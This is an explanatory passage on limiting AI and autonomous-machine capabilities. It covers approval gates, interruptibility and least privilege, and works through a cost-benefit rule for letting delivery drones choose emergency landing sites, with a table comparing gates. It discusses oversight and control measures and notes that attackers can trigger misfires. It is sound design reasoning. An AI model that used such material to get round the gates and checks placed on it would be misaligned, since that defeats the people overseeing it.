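Designers can also limit what the system itself can do. A system with little *autonomy* needs a person's approval before it acts. One with little *generality* can do only a narrow range of tasks, and one with little *intelligence* can't work out complicated plans. A chess program may play better than any human but be unable to send an email. A general assistant that waits for approval can help with many tasks but can't carry out a bad plan alone.

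Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including interruptibility, human oversight, least privilege and runtime assurance. Interruptibility and oversight restrict how independently an agent acts without necessarily making it less intelligent. A company that sorts invoices could go further and use a small model trained only for that job. It would have far fewer unexpected abilities, and the company could test it on most of the documents it was likely to process.

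The main objection to weakening a system is that it may then fail when something unforeseen happens. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that autonomous machines need sensors, actuators and spare capacity beyond the minimum for their usual tasks. Its example is a factory vehicle whose path is blocked by a large unknown object. With a camera, a robotic arm and access to pictures online, the vehicle could find out that the object is an empty cardboard box and push it aside. A vehicle that can only follow its route would have to wait.

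Marron and colleagues base their argument on examples and discussions with professionals, not on a comparison of machines with and without these extras. The same arm could also knock over a stack of glass. They suggest general rules for such cases, such as that a machine should slow down when it can't understand what is happening. But recognising that it doesn't understand takes an ability that a very limited machine may lack.

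How much is lost by limiting a machine's abilities depends on what happens when it stops. An invoice system can set a strange document aside for a person to read, so its owner loses little by choosing a limited model. A drone with a failing battery has to come down somewhere within minutes. Removing its ability to find a landing site would simplify its behaviour but probably make the outcome worse.

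### Deciding whether to grant a capability

A designer can compare the benefit and the danger of a capability with a simple rule. The machine should have it if

chance of needing it × harm it prevents > chance of a misfire × harm the misfire causes

Suppose a company is deciding whether its delivery drones may choose an emergency landing site by themselves. The numbers here are illustrative. In 10,000 flights, a drone needs this ability once, and using it prevents a crash that would do 100 units of harm. In those flights, drones also make five emergency landings by mistake, and each does 30 units of harm, for example because the drone comes down on a road. The ability prevents 100 units of harm but causes 150, so the company should not grant it in this form.

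A gate can change the answer by blocking misfires, but it usually blocks some real emergency landings too, so the designer has to adjust both sides of the rule.

| Gate | Real emergency landings blocked | Misfires blocked | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| A second, independent sensor has to agree | 10% | 95% | 90 | 7.5 | +82.5 |
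| A second program checks the same sensor | 10% | 20% | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| A remote operator has to approve | 80% | 99% | 20 | 1.5 | +18.5 |

The independent sensor is the best choice here. The operator blocks even more misfires but often answers too late to help in a real emergency. The second program does little good because a faulty sensor gives both programs the same wrong reading. A physical limit that always kept the drone's descent slow enough for people to move aside would not make misfires less common, but each would do less harm.

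The chances in the rule are hard to estimate, especially for events nobody foresaw. Marron and colleagues explain that people will invent things after the machine is in use, and that owners will take it to places its developers never considered. They add that several unusual events may happen together, and that attackers look for the weaknesses developers missed. An attacker who discovers how to trigger a misfire can repeat it at will, so past flights are a poor guide to how often misfires will happen.

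A good gate makes the decision less dependent on these guesses. Suppose the company knows only that a drone needs an emergency landing somewhere between once in 1,000 flights and once in 100,000. Without a gate, the ability prevents between 10 and 1,000 units of harm per 10,000 flights and causes 150, so the company can't tell whether to grant it. With the independent sensor, it prevents between 9 and 900 units and causes 7.5, so granting it is the better choice across the whole range. The margin is thin if emergencies are as rare as once in 100,000 flights. In that case, if the sensor blocked 93 per cent of misfires instead of 95, the ability would cause 10.5 units of harm and prevent only 9, so it would be better not to grant it.

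The company could improve its estimates by having the software record when and where it would have landed, without letting it act. In 30,000 flights, the company would expect about 15 misfires, enough to estimate roughly how often they happen, but only three real emergencies, too few to learn much about the benefit. Even a long trial would probably include few of the rare combinations of conditions that make a reserve most valuable or most dangerous.
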